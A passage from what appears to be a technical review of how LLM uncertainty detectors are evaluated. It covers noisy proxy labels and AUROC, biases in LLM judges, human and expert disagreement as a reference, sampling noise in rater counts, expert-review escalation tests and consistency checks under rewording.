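If 10% of the proxy labels are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.66. The better detector still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 and might disappear in a small sample. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that good detectors lose the most. At the same error rate, a perfect detector scores 0.90, while one that guesses stays at 0.50.

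The loss is larger when the model is usually right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula that doesn't assume equal numbers, and it simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers marked as right that are right, and b is the share of answers marked as wrong that are wrong. If the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the marks have 10% random errors, the function marks 18 answers as wrong, nine of which are right. So b is 0.5, a is 0.99, and the detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of about 0.65.

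Anyone who knows a and b can reverse this calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach to evaluating models, building the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate instead of treating its marks as the truth. For a detector, a sample of human marks would supply a and b, but the correction would work only if the errors were random.

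### Errors that follow the detector's score

The same number of errors can distort AUROC much more if they fall on particular answers than if they are random. Amit and colleagues calculate that errors in a share p of the marks can move AUROC by as much as 2p. With 10% errors, that is 0.20, whereas random errors lowered our detector's AUROC by 0.06.

Santilli and colleagues prove when errors distort the ranking of detectors. They sort the pairs of answers behind the AUROC into four kinds, according to whether each answer is really right or wrong. If the errors don't depend on a detector's score, the detector does as well on each kind of pair as it would with perfect marks. The shares of the four kinds depend only on the correctness function, so every detector's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor. But if the function tends to mark an answer right when one detector is confident, whatever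 the truth, that detector more often gives the higher confidence to the answer marked right in all four kinds of pair. Other detectors don't get this advantage, so the ranking can be distorted.

Santilli and colleagues conclude that the measured AUROC must then exceed the true one. Strictly, the measured AUROC must only be higher than it would have been with random errors, and it exceeds the true value if the bias is larger than the shrinkage. Their point about rankings holds in either case.

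A detector doesn't normally use the correctness labels, and the correctness function doesn't use the detector's score. If the labels and scores are related among equally correct answers, some property of the question or answer must affect both. Length is the obvious candidate. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, as the Paris example shows. A detector that multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens also rates long answers as more uncertain, because their products are lower.

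An invented example shows how badly errors in proxy labels can distort a detector's score. A model gives 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and 25 of each are long. One detector uses only length and rates long answers as uncertain. Another ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. The correctness function marks 20 of the 25 long correct answers as incorrect and makes no other errors.

| Detector | True AUROC | With 20 random errors | With 20 errors on long right answers |
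|---|---|---|---|
| Measures only length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Ignores length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The useless detector now beats the good one.

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real data, using eight uncertainty methods, four models, four question sets and seven correctness functions. Changing only the correctness function changed the methods' ranking. They also had four people mark each of 450 answers. LLM judges agreed best with the human marks, while most word-overlap and similarity measures agreed poorly. Using an answer's token or character count as its uncertainty score was competitive when the overlap and similarity measures decided correctness, but came last when LLM judges did.

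Errors in proxy labels also affect the scores of detectors that read activations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several methods first with ROUGE-L and then with an LLM judge. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. EigenScore, which Yu and colleagues also tested, is the only method in the table that reads activations. Perplexity reflects how improbable the answer's tokens are on average.

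| Method | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with LLM judge | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.63 |

When the judge replaces ROUGE-L, EigenScore goes from first to second and semantic entropy from last to first. Perplexity's score falls by 31%. (The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score instead of the starting score.) Length probably explains much of EigenScore's fall, but it's a poor explanation for perplexity's. Perplexity gave long answers lower uncertainty, so it should have done worse under ROUGE-L. Nobody has identified what else caused its fall. With a Llama model on TriviaQA, however, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher under the judge.

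Length is also a real clue to errors in some settings. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge marked them, and the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, against 0.694 for EigenScore. By contrast, length ranked last under the judges of Santilli and colleagues, but they asked for a single brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length to exploit. A sensible check is to compare only answers of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did. Its detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length bands.

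Probes carry an additional risk because researchers often use proxy labels to train them as well as to test them. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels can learn to predict ROUGE-L's mistakes, which raises its score if ROUGE-L also labels the test answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) avoids the simplest form of this problem by using a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

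LLM judges are better than word overlap, but a judge that agrees well with people can still misrank detectors. Ilia and Aziz had people mark four models' answers to 300 questions, then compared seven output-based uncertainty scores under human and automatic marks. For Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best score under human marks, with an AUROC of 0.79. Automatic marking methods that agreed well with people lowered its AUROC by 0.06 on average. The worst methods lowered it by 0.37, to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Random marking errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it, so the worst methods' errors were probably systematic, although each comparison used only 100 answers.

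Among judges with similarly high agreement with people, some reproduced the human ranking of the detectors much better than others. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend ranking the detectors twice on the same sample, once with human marks and once with the judge's, and checking whether the two orders match. In their experiments, about a hundred human-marked answers per setting were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

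### Choosing a favourable correctness function, and averaging over judges

If the correctness function affects the ranking, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the function after seeing the results. To measure how much better, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three, first using an average over many LLM judges and then using whichever correctness function and settings suited that method best.

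| Method | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| EigenScore | 12.5% | 25.0% |

This doesn't show that anyone has done it deliberately. A researcher who tries three thresholds in good faith and keeps the one whose results seem clearest will get part of the same effect. Naming the correctness function before running the test would prevent both deliberate and unintentional selection.

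Their remedy is to use several judges that differ in model, prompt and random sampling, compute a separate AUROC from each judge's marks, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08, as large as many of the differences between methods. Four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40.

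The halving is weaker evidence than it appears. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated the standard deviation by sampling at random with replacement from the AUROCs of 14 judge runs. The standard deviation of an average of n such draws is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging four draws halves it no matter how similar the judges are. If all 14 runs mark the same wrong answer as correct, that error is present in every draw and does not affect the standard deviation.

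Averaging AUROCs doesn't undo the shrinkage from random errors either. If five judges each make 10% random errors, our detector's measured AUROC is 0.74 with each judge's labels, so the average is also 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer reduces the shrinkage if the judges err independently, because the vote is then wrong less than 1% of the time and the measured AUROC is 0.795. Voting doesn't help if the judges all make the same errors.

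### Judging without a reference answer

Ielanskyi and colleagues gave all their judges a reference answer in the prompt. The judges in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* also only compare two texts and are never asked for their own opinion. Santilli and colleagues told even their human markers to ignore what they knew and compare the answer with the reference. The good agreement between judges and people is therefore about whether two short texts mean the same thing. We can infer little from it about how well a judge would mark advice, for which no reference exists.

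One test by Ielanskyi and colleagues suggests that judging answers by whether they match a reference can distort the ranking of uncertainty methods. They used writing tasks in which software can check whether a text meets stated constraints. Many different texts can meet them, so a judge that checks whether an answer means the same as the reference may reject correct answers. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presented the reference as one example, produced rankings of the uncertainty methods that correlated with those based on the software checks.

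Without a reference, a judge has to rely on what it has learned, and models tend to learn the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing a strong judge from a rival developer therefore only partly solves the problem.

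Kim and colleagues used each model as a judge, treating its answers as correct when grading the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Widespread misconceptions are the main concern for detectors. If the model confidently repeats one and the judge makes the same error, the judge marks the answer correct and the detector's low uncertainty score counts as a success. Santilli and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence inflates AUROC. Kim and colleagues didn't test detectors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

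Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't fully stop it from grading by what it learned earlier. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and instructed judges to grade against them. The judges often failed to follow references that conflicted with what they had learned. These references were artificial, but a similar failure could happen whenever a correct reference contradicts a common misconception.

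There is less evidence on longer, open-ended answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a legal judgment. Another model graded their answers, and its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The study covers only one exam and models that are now old, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how well model judges perform today.

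Checking the judge is also harder when human raters disagree for good reasons. Researchers usually reduce several ratings to a single "gold" label per item and choose the judge that matches it best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that this can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those chosen by other methods.

### Marking the factual claims in advice

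Nobody can mark a whole piece of advice right or wrong, but it often contains claims that can be checked. For example, a reply about how to refuse a friend another loan might include a claim about how unpaid loans are taxed, as well as a view on how honest to be. A researcher can mark the tax claim and leave the rest. Researchers usually split the reply into claims, look for evidence on each, mark it supported or unsupported, and test whether the detector gives higher uncertainty scores to the unsupported ones. Obeso and colleagues did much the same with names, dates and citations.

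The judge needs the evidence the answer was based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model's answer, written from three retrieved passages, that contained an error. A judge flagged the answer when given the passages but missed the error when given only the answer.

Both the splitting and the checking introduce errors. Amit and colleagues avoided these errors by designing tasks whose long outputs have exactly one correct version, such as multiplying two matrices. They tested more than 50 models with confidence scores based mainly on token probabilities. The scores mostly failed to separate right from wrong matrix entries and similar small units, though they did better on whole lines. The study didn't test probes, which may do better, and a matrix entry isn't much like a claim in a piece of advice.

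The distinction between computing AUROC over pooled claims and computing it within each reply is also useful for advice. Suppose a model writes one reply with ten claims about cooking, nine of them right, and another with ten claims about tax law, three of them right. A detector gives every cooking claim the same low uncertainty and every tax claim the same high uncertainty. The AUROC is 0.81 over all 20 claims but 0.50 within each reply, where every claim has the same score. A user who wants to know which sentence to check needs the within-reply figure, but many evaluations report only the pooled one.

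A good result within replies would show that the detector finds factual errors in advice, but not that it detects bad advice, because a reply can contain only true statements and still leave out what the person needed to know.

### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric, which is a list of criteria written before anyone sees the replies, can cover omissions. For example, it might say that a reply about refusing a loan should suggest wording and shouldn't advise lying. A judge scores each reply against the criteria, and the researcher tests whether the detector's uncertainty is higher for replies that score badly. The target is the chance of failing the rubric, which is narrower than the chance of giving bad advice but has a definition that others can inspect.

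Giving judges a rubric doesn't make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with another kind of automatic judge, decision models from two vendors. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort and explicit instructions about the suspected cause. They also tended to give lower scores than the human raters. The paper's data can't distinguish among the possible reasons it lists, which include overly literal reading, similar training, and conventions that the raters followed but the rubric didn't state.

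Averaging over these judges would therefore give a stable score that is wrong in a consistent direction. A researcher who uses a rubric still needs people to score a sample of replies, and should check that the detectors rank in the same order on that sample under the human scores as under the rubric scores.

On value questions, what a detector's score means depends on what the rubric rewards. People with opposite views on assisted dying could accept a rubric that requires a reply to state the law correctly and give the main arguments on each side. If the rubric also rewards a particular conclusion, a detector that passes has learned to predict when the model's conclusion will differ from that of whoever wrote the rubric.

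## Human and expert disagreement as the reference

Researchers can test a detector against human disagreement, which does not require people to accept one standard. They collect separate judgements of each item from many people, measure how much the judgements vary, and check whether the detector gives higher scores to items with more variation. The detector's target is then the expected split in human judgements, which exists for value questions as well as factual ones.

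The usual measure of spread is the entropy of people's answers or, for yes-or-no questions, the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share who answer yes. If 70 of 100 people find a remark offensive, the entropy is 0.61 nats and the variance is 0.21. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions with human ratings by correlating predicted with actual variance across items and by averaging the gap between predicted and actual shares.

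The two results can differ a lot. Suppose 10%, 30% and 50% of people find three remarks offensive, and a model predicts 90%, 70% and 50%. The variances match exactly, so their correlation is perfect, but the average gap is 40 points and the model gets the majority view wrong on the first two remarks. An uncertainty score doesn't indicate which answer people favour, so only the correlation applies to a detector.

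### Surveys and quizzes

In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) gave ten small models 2,998 questions from public opinion surveys and asked which answer they most agreed with. For every model, the entropy of its probabilities over the options correlated at 0.5 or higher with the entropy of the public's answers. But the models picked the public's favourite answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for random guessing, and their rankings of the options matched the public's hardly better than random rankings would.

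A model can be uncertain about the same questions as people while preferring different answers. The number of options may explain part of this shared uncertainty. For both people and models, the maximum entropy is 0.69 nats with two options and 1.61 with five, and the paper's entropy formula doesn't adjust for the difference.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 30 models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* and divided each entropy by its maximum. One of their question sets, ProtoQA, has 8,724 questions of pure preference or opinion, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach. The correlations on ProtoQA were statistically significant but very weak. That fits the explanation about the number of options, although the questions differ in other ways too. Small samples can't be the reason, since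 each question had about 89 respondents on average. The instruct versions, which most people use, generally matched human uncertainty less well than the base versions.

The 2026 study also trained linear regression probes to predict the entropy of older adults' answers to 421 general-knowledge questions from a model's activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the human entropies at the best layer, compared with 0.32 for the best score from the model's output. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on human entropies and the output scores were not. The probe may also have learned how obscure each fact is, since people's answers to a question with one right answer vary mainly because few of them know it. Moore and colleagues trained no probes on the preference questions, where obscurity would be a less likely explanation.

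A detector that reads only a model's output may find little sign of uncertainty on moral questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences but gave nearly the same answer every time on dilemmas where human responses were more graded.

### Subjective labels and moral disputes

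Rating tasks with no agreed answer, such as judging whether a post is hateful, provide more data on disagreement. Ni and colleagues asked language models from 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict how human raters would split on five such tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on thousands of human ratings. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual variance in ratings. For the language models, it shows the best result from any size.

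| Rating task | Small text classifier | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The small classifier uses only the text of the post, not the large model's activations, yet it predicts disagreement over hate speech with a correlation of 0.55. So a correlation of 0.5 from a probe on the same posts doesn't show that the probe measures any doubt in the model. Researchers who test a probe this way should train a text-only classifier on the same ratings and report both results. The small classifier fails almost completely on chatbot replies, so a good result from a probe there would be stronger evidence that it measures the model's doubt.

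In 95% of comparisons, asking a model what share of raters would say yes predicted the variance in their answers better than sampling ten answers from the model. On the most disputed items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample, their reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that every rater would apply the guidelines the same way.

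A model can also be trained directly to match human disagreement. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, reward a model when its stated confidence is close to the share of raters who chose its answer. They report better alignment on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. Under this reward, a model that labels a joke sarcastic should state 0.6 if three of five raters did the same, however stable its own answer is. Its stated confidence is then a prediction of how raters will answer, so a match with their disagreement is no longer evidence about the model's own uncertainty.

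In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict has at least 50 verdicts, far more than most rating tasks provide. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to classify whether the comment behind each verdict sounded certain. The majority was usually the more certain side when opinion was lopsided, but either side could be more certain when opinion was almost evenly split.

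Their experiment shows why raters must judge separately. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then answered again. Among those who were shown how the Reddit users had divided before answering again, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views. Reddit users can read one another's comments before posting, so their verdicts probably aren't fully independent.

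*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It trained probes on moral scenarios and found that the model's behaviour tended to vary more on scenarios where the probes conflicted, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.36. Complicated or ambiguous wording may have caused both the conflict and the variation.

### Probes on LLM judges

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on human preferences and on answers that are objectively right or wrong. The LLM judges read a question and two responses, write out their reasoning, and choose the better response. A probe predicts whether that choice is right, using linear regression on the activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer.

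Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 pairs of responses. Half are correctness pairs, with one right and one wrong response to a question in a field such as mathematics, science or coding. The other half are preference pairs, where a verdict counts as right if it matches the human choice. They then tested the probes on further pairs of both types and on two benchmarks not used in training. JudgeBench has 620 difficult correctness pairs, and RewardBench has about 3,000 easier pairs, many from chat.

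The table gives calibration error (lower is better) for two of the judges. The vote uses the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the most common one.

| Judge | Confidence from | Correctness pairs | Preference pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Judge's own statement | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B | Vote | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
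| Llama 70B | Probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Judge's own statement | 0.108 | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B | Vote | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B | Probe | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

Radharapu and colleagues tested six judges of this conventional design. The probe had the lowest error for all six on correctness pairs and on JudgeBench. For five of the six, its error was higher on preference pairs than on correctness pairs. On preference pairs, the vote had slightly lower error than the probe for both Qwen judges, but it used ten times as much compute.

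In principle, a probe can learn how people split on preference pairs even if each pair records only one person's choice. If 70% of people would side with the judge on some type of pair, predicting 0.7 minimizes the expected Brier score. But good calibration doesn't show that the probe has learned these splits. The judges matched the human choice on about 63% of preference pairs on average, and a probe that always returned 0.63 would be well calibrated without identifying any pairs that divide people.

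Results on the unseen benchmarks help show how serious this problem is. The Llama 70B judge was right on about 66% of pairs from the training sources. Always predicting 0.66 would give a calibration error under 0.02 on JudgeBench, where the judge was right 64% of the time, which is better than the probe's error. On RewardBench, where the judge was right 89% of the time, the same prediction would give an error of 0.23, compared with 0.067 for the probe. This suggests that the probe responds to easier pairs, but not enough. For all six judges, the probe was worse calibrated on RewardBench than the judge's stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that probes give cautious estimates, while the models' usual overconfidence happens to suit an easy benchmark.

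The probes were weaker at ranking than at calibration. On JudgeBench, their AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, and for five of them it was within two points of the AUROC of the judge's stated confidence.

That closeness may arise partly because the probe detects doubts the judge has already written down. The prompt tells the judge to voice any doubt in its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and Radharapu and colleagues intend the probe to use these hedges. By the last token, the activations contain information about everything the judge has written, including remarks such as "I'm not entirely sure". Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the written reasoning alone would show how much the activations add.

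### Carelessness, vague questions and real differences of view

People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to their opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. It cites a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. If everyone shares one view but gives the wrong answer by accident 15% of the time, two answers differ in about 25% of cases (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255), whether they come from the same person or from two different people. A disagreement rate of 25% therefore needn't involve any difference of opinion, and showing raters some of the items twice is the way to check.

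Some disagreement is clearly not random. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), fine-tuned language models predicted the ratings of disputed texts better when they received an identifier for each rater. An identifier would be little help if the ratings were random errors, so these raters probably had stable views or habits. However, separating a minority view from careless answers takes a lot of data. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each group's opinions while allowing for careless raters. In simulations where 10% of the ratings were spam, it needed more ratings per item as the minority group shrank. With few raters, some items had no ratings from the minority.

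Vague instructions are a separate cause of disagreement, and researchers can test for them by rewriting the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. On one task, agreement among the coders was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.64 after they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The three coders were the researchers themselves and had seen the texts before, which may account for some of the rise. Agreement between the coders and most recent models also rose.

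The models also disagreed more with one another about the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that say yes, so 0 means full agreement and 0.5 an even split. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. A detector could correlate with human disagreement on these texts just by responding to unclear rules. On a value question, the disagreement worth predicting is what remains when the question is clear and people give the same answer when asked again.

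### The sampling problem

If a population splits 70 to 30, five randomly chosen raters are unanimous with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. They split four to one 39% of the time and three to two 44% of the time. In 16% of samples, most of the five raters hold the population's minority view.

This noise limits how well even a perfect detector can do. The table shows an example in which everyone agrees on half the questions and people split 70 to 30 on the other half. It gives the expected correlation between the disagreement researchers would measure and the output of a detector that returns the true chance that two people disagree.

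| Raters per item | Chance that all agree on a 70–30 question | Perfect detector's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.91 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with two raters per item but mediocre with twenty. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reached a similar number from real ratings, finding that 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of polarisation and that further raters add little. The number of raters needed also depends on the measure, so *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) drew subsamples of 3 to 100 raters and tracked each measure separately.

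Small samples also bias entropy downwards. The entropy of a 70–30 split is 0.61 nats, but with five raters the average measured value is 0.49. A standard correction adds (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of answers in use and n the number of raters. Here it adds 0.10 and brings the average to 0.59. Another option is to count the share of rater pairs that disagree, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, do:

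D = 2 × (number who say yes) × (number who say no) / (n(n − 1))

For the 70–30 question, D averages 0.42 regardless of the number of raters, exactly the chance that two random people disagree. D is still noisy for any single item.

Corrections become less dependable when there are many possible answers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies how much of an emotion classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree. The main dataset averages only 3.41 raters per text. Inoshita uses empirical Bayes, which learns common patterns of agreement from all the texts and applies them to each one. If two raters choose "joy" and one chooses "surprise", the estimate for that text uses these patterns as well as the three votes.

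With seven emotion categories, estimates of the unavoidable error rate ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the estimator. Inoshita therefore reports a range and accepts a conclusion only if it holds at both ends. Two further precautions would also suit detector tests. One is to build the reference from half of the raters and score against the other half, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both. The other is to estimate how often raters answer at random and remove that share of the disagreement, which lowered the bottom of the range to 0.197.

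### When physicians disagree over model answers

For each case in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians judged whether a model's response to a health conversation met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The sampling problem is acute here because about 94% of cases had exactly two graders. If physicians in general would split 70 to 30 on a case, two of them would still agree more often than not.

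Separate groups of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which allows a comparison:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, and real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is a problem for using the disagreement as a reference for medical uncertainty. The graders were judging a response, and two physicians who don't know which treatment is best can easily agree that a response should have said the best treatment is unclear. A detector that correctly gave high scores to medically ambiguous cases would still show no correlation with the graders' disagreement.

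Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of it. A classifier that used features such as length and wording predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and one that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. Chance probably explains some of this, because two graders can happen to agree on a contested case. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the 22.5% comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a large share, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

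### Is expert disagreement the right target?

There is a good case for using human or expert disagreement as the reference on contested questions. Someone deciding whether to have a risky operation would want to know that a second surgeon might well advise against it. They can't learn this from the model's own consistency or from its accuracy against the majority view. Ni and colleagues describe an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error when the majority counts as correct, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who chose the other label.

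Experts can agree and be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and few suspected the bacterium that causes many of them. In 1975, a detector that gave the accepted explanation a high uncertainty score would have failed a test against expert disagreement. The same problem arises with any error that experts share with the model. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which develops a statistical test for LLM judges, simulates a bias common to people and the model and describes it as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. The choice of experts also affects the result. A panel of hospice doctors and a panel of moral philosophers could divide quite differently on assisted dying, and a detector couldn't match both.

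A more basic objection is that a detector may predict controversy without measuring the model's uncertainty. The small text classifier already does this for hate speech. People can split evenly on a question even when everyone on both sides is certain. To separate controversy from uncertainty in a model, researchers could take questions with the same human split and check whether the score is higher where the model's own answers vary more. They could also test questions on which people agree but the model's answers vary, and if the score stays low on those, the detector is tracking controversy.

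A detector that tracks expert disagreement would be useful if its makers described it accurately. The warning "Experts often disagree about this" is helpful on a reply about assisted dying, and expert disagreement is the right evidence for that warning, but it doesn't support the warning "this answer may be wrong".

### The escalation test

Organisations often want a detector to decide which outputs a person should check. They can test this use directly, without an answer key. Experts who can't see the detector's scores review a mixture of flagged and unflagged outputs, and the researchers compare how often the experts make substantive revisions to each group.

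Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 replies. Experts review all 200, along with 200 chosen at random from the other 800, in shuffled order. If they revise 60 of the flagged replies and 24 of the unflagged ones, the revision rates are 30% and 12%, a difference of 18 points with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 26. The random sample of unflagged replies is essential because, without it, the 30% rate could simply reflect how often experts revise any reply.

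Hiding the scores matters because people respond to signs of other people's confidence. When Chen and colleagues showed participants only how certain the Reddit users on each side had been, 10.6% changed their verdict or became less confident, twice the rate among those who saw nothing. A reviewer who knows that a reply was flagged may look for something to change.

Researchers should also compare the rates within each topic, since a detector could otherwise pass just by flagging every legal reply. Experts' inconsistency, by contrast, makes a detector look worse than it is. If they make the wrong decision by accident 15% of the time, the difference between the rates shrinks to 70% of its true size, so an observed difference of 18 points would correspond to a true difference of about 26 points. Researchers could estimate that error rate by having the experts review some replies twice.

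On value questions, a revision may show only that the reviewer holds a different view. Sending each reply to two reviewers with opposing views helps distinguish errors from differences of opinion. For example, if a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying both correct a statement about the law, the reply probably contained an error, but if only one of them rewrites the conclusion, the reply is contested.

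A clear difference in revision rates still doesn't make it safe to skip the unflagged replies. In the example, a 12% revision rate among the 800 unflagged replies means about 96 of them need changes, compared with 60 of the flagged replies.

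## Consistency of answers and confidence when the question is reworded

Consistency checks need neither expert reviewers nor an answer key. A researcher words the same question in two ways that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks whether the model's answer or confidence changes. For example, the truth about assisted dying, whatever it is, doesn't depend on whether the question begins "Should a doctor" or "Is it right for a doctor to".

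### Five checks

| Check | What should hold | Usual measure of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The answer stays the same when only the wording changes | Share of pairs of wordings with different answers |
| Reordered options | The model picks the same option wherever it appears in the list | Share of swaps that change the choice |
| Negation | A model that agrees with "they should" disagrees with "they should not" | Difference in the rate of endorsement |
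| Irrelevant change to a moral case | The verdict stays the same when a morally irrelevant detail changes | Difference in the rate of each verdict |
| Repeated asking | Answers change more often on questions with higher uncertainty scores | Concordance between the score and the rate of change |

Language models often assign different probabilities to the same answers when a question is reworded. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the same options when asked about a sentence and then about its paraphrase. The correlation averaged below 0.2 for every model except one, which exceeded 0.7. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a model could give a pre-filled default choice a high probability under one wording and almost none under a trivial rewording.

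For reordered options, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. A model that guesses at random breaks this rule on half of all swaps, and one that always picks the first option breaks it on every swap. A violation rate near 50% therefore suggests guessing, while a much higher rate suggests a bias towards a position in the list.

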